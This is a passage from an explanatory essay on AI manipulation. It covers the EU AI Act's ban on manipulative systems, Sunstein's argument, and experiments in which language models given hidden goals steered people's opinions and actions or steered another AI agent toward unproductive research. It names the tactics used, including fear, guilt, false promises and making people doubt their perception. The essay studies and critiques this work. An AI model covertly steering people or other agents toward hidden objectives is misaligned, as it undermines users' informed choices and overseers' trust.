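Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act is an attempt to turn such criteria into law. It prohibits companies and others from selling or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Its objective or its effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
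- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "purposefully" and "or its effect" seem to conflict over whether the ban requires intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written before the final text, connected "purposefully" with a system's intent. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. A company can't defend itself by showing that nobody planned the deceptive technique its chatbot learned during training.

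According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and respects people's autonomy. Because the guidelines are not binding, courts may interpret the article differently.

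If the estate agent were a chatbot, his story about the damp meter would probably meet the conditions. The story is deceptive and prevents the buyer from making an informed decision, she wouldn't otherwise have bought the house, and a damp house could cost her a lot. Using the same trick to sell her an umbrella probably wouldn't break this rule, because the harm is too small, though other consumer laws might apply.

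The condition about what people would otherwise have decided excludes very little, because every message that changes a decision meets it, including the honest mediator's. "Informed decision" is therefore the most important phrase for reframing. It works for a buyer who misunderstands a meter, but it is less helpful when a chatbot has changed what someone wants, because she may know every relevant fact and still decide differently than she would have a year earlier.

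In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) raises a related worry about chatbots used for therapy. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it is unlikely to prevent harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot might reinforce a user's negative feelings for months through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook mentions a British man whose chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen and reassured him that he wasn't mad for thinking of himself as an assassin. To apply Article 5(1)(a) to such a case, a court would have to search a long series of messages for the technique that distorted his behaviour, even though the important change may have been in how he saw himself.

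Krook also doubts that it is enough to tell users they are talking to an AI system, as the Act's transparency rules require. People can become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is an AI, and Krook cites evidence that labelling it as one may even increase their trust.

Cass Sunstein proposes broader protection in his 2025 book *Manipulation*. He argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, which governments as well as companies should respect. Roughly, he considers manipulation a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. But he sees problems with making this a general legal right, because the word "manipulation" is vague and could cover a lot of ordinary behaviour. He therefore thinks lawmakers should begin by banning particular practices, such as hidden fees, that take people's money or time without their real consent. He compares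 this kind of manipulation to theft.

A list of banned practices is much easier for companies and courts to follow than a general definition. Such a list works best where everyone can agree on what the victim lost. People would agree that a customer who pays a hidden fee of 20 euros has lost 20 euros, but they could disagree about whether the chess fan lost many evenings or found a hobby.

### An experiment with 10,101 people

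In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested how well the company's own language model, Gemini 3 Pro, can manipulate people when told to. They define manipulation as persuasion that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. On this definition, manipulation always does some harm as a process, because it doesn't respect the person's reasoning. It leads to a harmful outcome only if it works and leaves the person worse off. The study measured the process and the outcome separately.

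The nine studies included 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. They gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third of them read a set of one-sided cards. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. One version of the model was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics, while the other could choose its own methods but was instructed not to deceive people or make up information.

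Akbulut and colleagues separately counted people who crossed 50 to the favoured side and people who started on that side, or at exactly 50, and moved further in the favoured direction. Participants could also act on their final opinion by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by giving up part of their bonus to make a donation, back their investment plan or try the supplement. They learned only afterwards that the petitions and products weren't real.

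The table shows which differences between the groups were statistically significant.

| Topic | Changes of opinion | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More common with either version of the model than with the cards | Either version got more people to sign a petition than the cards did, but no measurable effect on donations |
| Finance | More common with either version, and strengthening was most common with manipulative instructions | Either version got more people to stake their bonus, but no measurable effect on requests for advice |
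| Health | Manipulative instructions led more people to switch sides, and the other version strengthened fewer opinions than the cards did | No measurable effect |

The researchers had another language model check the model's replies in the policy study for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies under manipulative instructions and in 8.8 percent under the other instructions. Yet the manipulative instructions made the model no better at changing people's opinions about policy or getting them to act on those opinions.

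Individual tactics were not consistently associated with success either. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

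The study shows that a conversation with a one-sided model often influences people more than one-sided cards do. It provides less evidence about manipulation, because the comparison groups differ in several ways. A conversation also holds people's attention and answers their questions, which an honest model could do too. To isolate the effect of manipulation, we would need to compare the manipulative model with one that argued for the same side using only honest arguments. The version without manipulative instructions comes close, but it still had a hidden goal and used some of the tactics.

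A count of tactics also can't distinguish an appeal to misplaced guilt from an appeal to guilt that people have good reason to feel.

The results may not apply everywhere. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the model did best in finance and worst in health. Participants weren't allowed to leave their browser window, so they couldn't look anything up. People who can check a claim or ask a friend may be harder to influence, although they don't always do so.

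### More persuasive and less accurate

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied how persuasion relates to accuracy in experiments published in *Science* in 2025. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, replies packed with facts were the most persuasive, while adapting replies to the individual made only a small difference. But where special training or instructions made models more persuasive, their claims also became less accurate.

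This doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people. Suppose a model makes 10 claims in a conversation and 9 are true. After being told to use more facts, it makes 20 claims and 15 are true. Its accuracy falls from 90 to 75 percent, but people now hear six more true claims as well as four more false ones, and either could have changed their minds. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's terms, the information part and the framing part may both have grown. Measuring how far opinions moved captures only the combined effect.

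The finding is still a problem for anyone who hopes that good arguments and honest influence go together. A model that makes many factual claims appears to be persuading people rationally, but a reader would need to check whether the claims are true as well as whether the model offered reasons.

### One AI agent redirecting another

AI systems can also influence one another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as giving another agent information, arguments or framings that it takes into its own reasoning. Lies count as deception instead, and threats as coercion. By this definition, truthful reframing is persuasion even if the sender hides its purpose.

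In one of their experiments, two AI agents worked as equals to study how well a strong AI model can learn from a weaker one. They shared a forum, a leaderboard and a file workspace. In some runs, the first agent had a hidden goal of steering the second towards an unproductive line of research. For each pair of models, the researchers aimed for 102 runs with this goal and 51 without it, each lasting up to 16 turns. Another language model then read the second agent's whole session and the forum, and scored from 0 to 1 how far the second agent's final research direction had shifted towards the one the first agent was promoting. A score of 0.5 or more counted as a change of direction.

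The hidden goal made such changes 21 percentage points more common on average. The increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 23 pairs of models, and no pair showed a significant decrease. The results depended heavily on which model did the persuading. Some had little or no measurable effect, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the rate by more than 62 points when paired with a copy of itself.

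These figures show the effect of giving an agent a hidden goal and telling it to persuade. Smith and colleagues did not separately analyse the runs in which the agent kept to honest persuasion, so some of the effect could come from false claims. The outcome also depends on the judgement of a single language model. The second agent may have changed direction because it came to expect better results from the new approach, or it may simply have gone along with another agent.

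### Measuring how people see the situation

All these experiments measure what people or AI agents believed or did in the end. So does *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests whether an interface that exposes manipulation can protect users. It defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective and measures success by how far users' beliefs shift. Such measures are cheap to collect, researchers can compare them across thousands of people, and a signed petition or a donation is harder to fake than an opinion.

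Experiments can be crude even when they measure belief. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, a move from 45 to 55 counted as switching sides, but a move from 5 to 45 did not. More importantly, two people can give the same answer while thinking they are playing quite different games. Anna did her share after any of her friend's three messages, so no one could tell from her choice which one she had heard.

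A researcher could find out by giving her one more piece of news and seeing whether she changes her mind. Cooperating gives her 3. The table shows her payoff for defecting after each combination, assuming the news affects nothing else.

| What the friend said | Then she learns that the client will never find out | Then she learns that Ben never trusted her |
|---|---|---|
| "The client will find out and hire someone else next time." | 5, so she defects | 2, so she cooperates |
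| "Think how much Ben's friendship means to you." | 2, so she cooperates | 2, so she cooperates |
| "You'd be taking advantage of someone who trusts you." | 2, so she cooperates | 5, so she defects |

Some experiments on people have used this approach. The Stockholm researchers let one player move first to find out whether a game's name changed what students expected or what they wanted. Charles and Kendall recorded what participants chose and also asked them how likely each causal story was.

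A new case can serve the same purpose. Suppose the house buyer has accepted the agent's story that sound walls always give a high reading, and then sees another house where the reading is low. She concludes that this house is damp and rejects it, although it has an 80 percent chance of being sound. A survey about the first house would record one false belief but miss the false rule behind it, which could mislead her for years.

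Researchers could add similar questions to experiments with chatbots. One policy in the Indian study would replace farm subsidies with payments straight into farmers' bank accounts, and one argument for it was that middlemen steal subsidised fertiliser. A participant who came to support the policy might have learned something about fertiliser, or she might now care more about corruption in general. If she also became more supportive of a plan to stop bribes for building permits, which has nothing to do with farming, the second explanation would be more likely.
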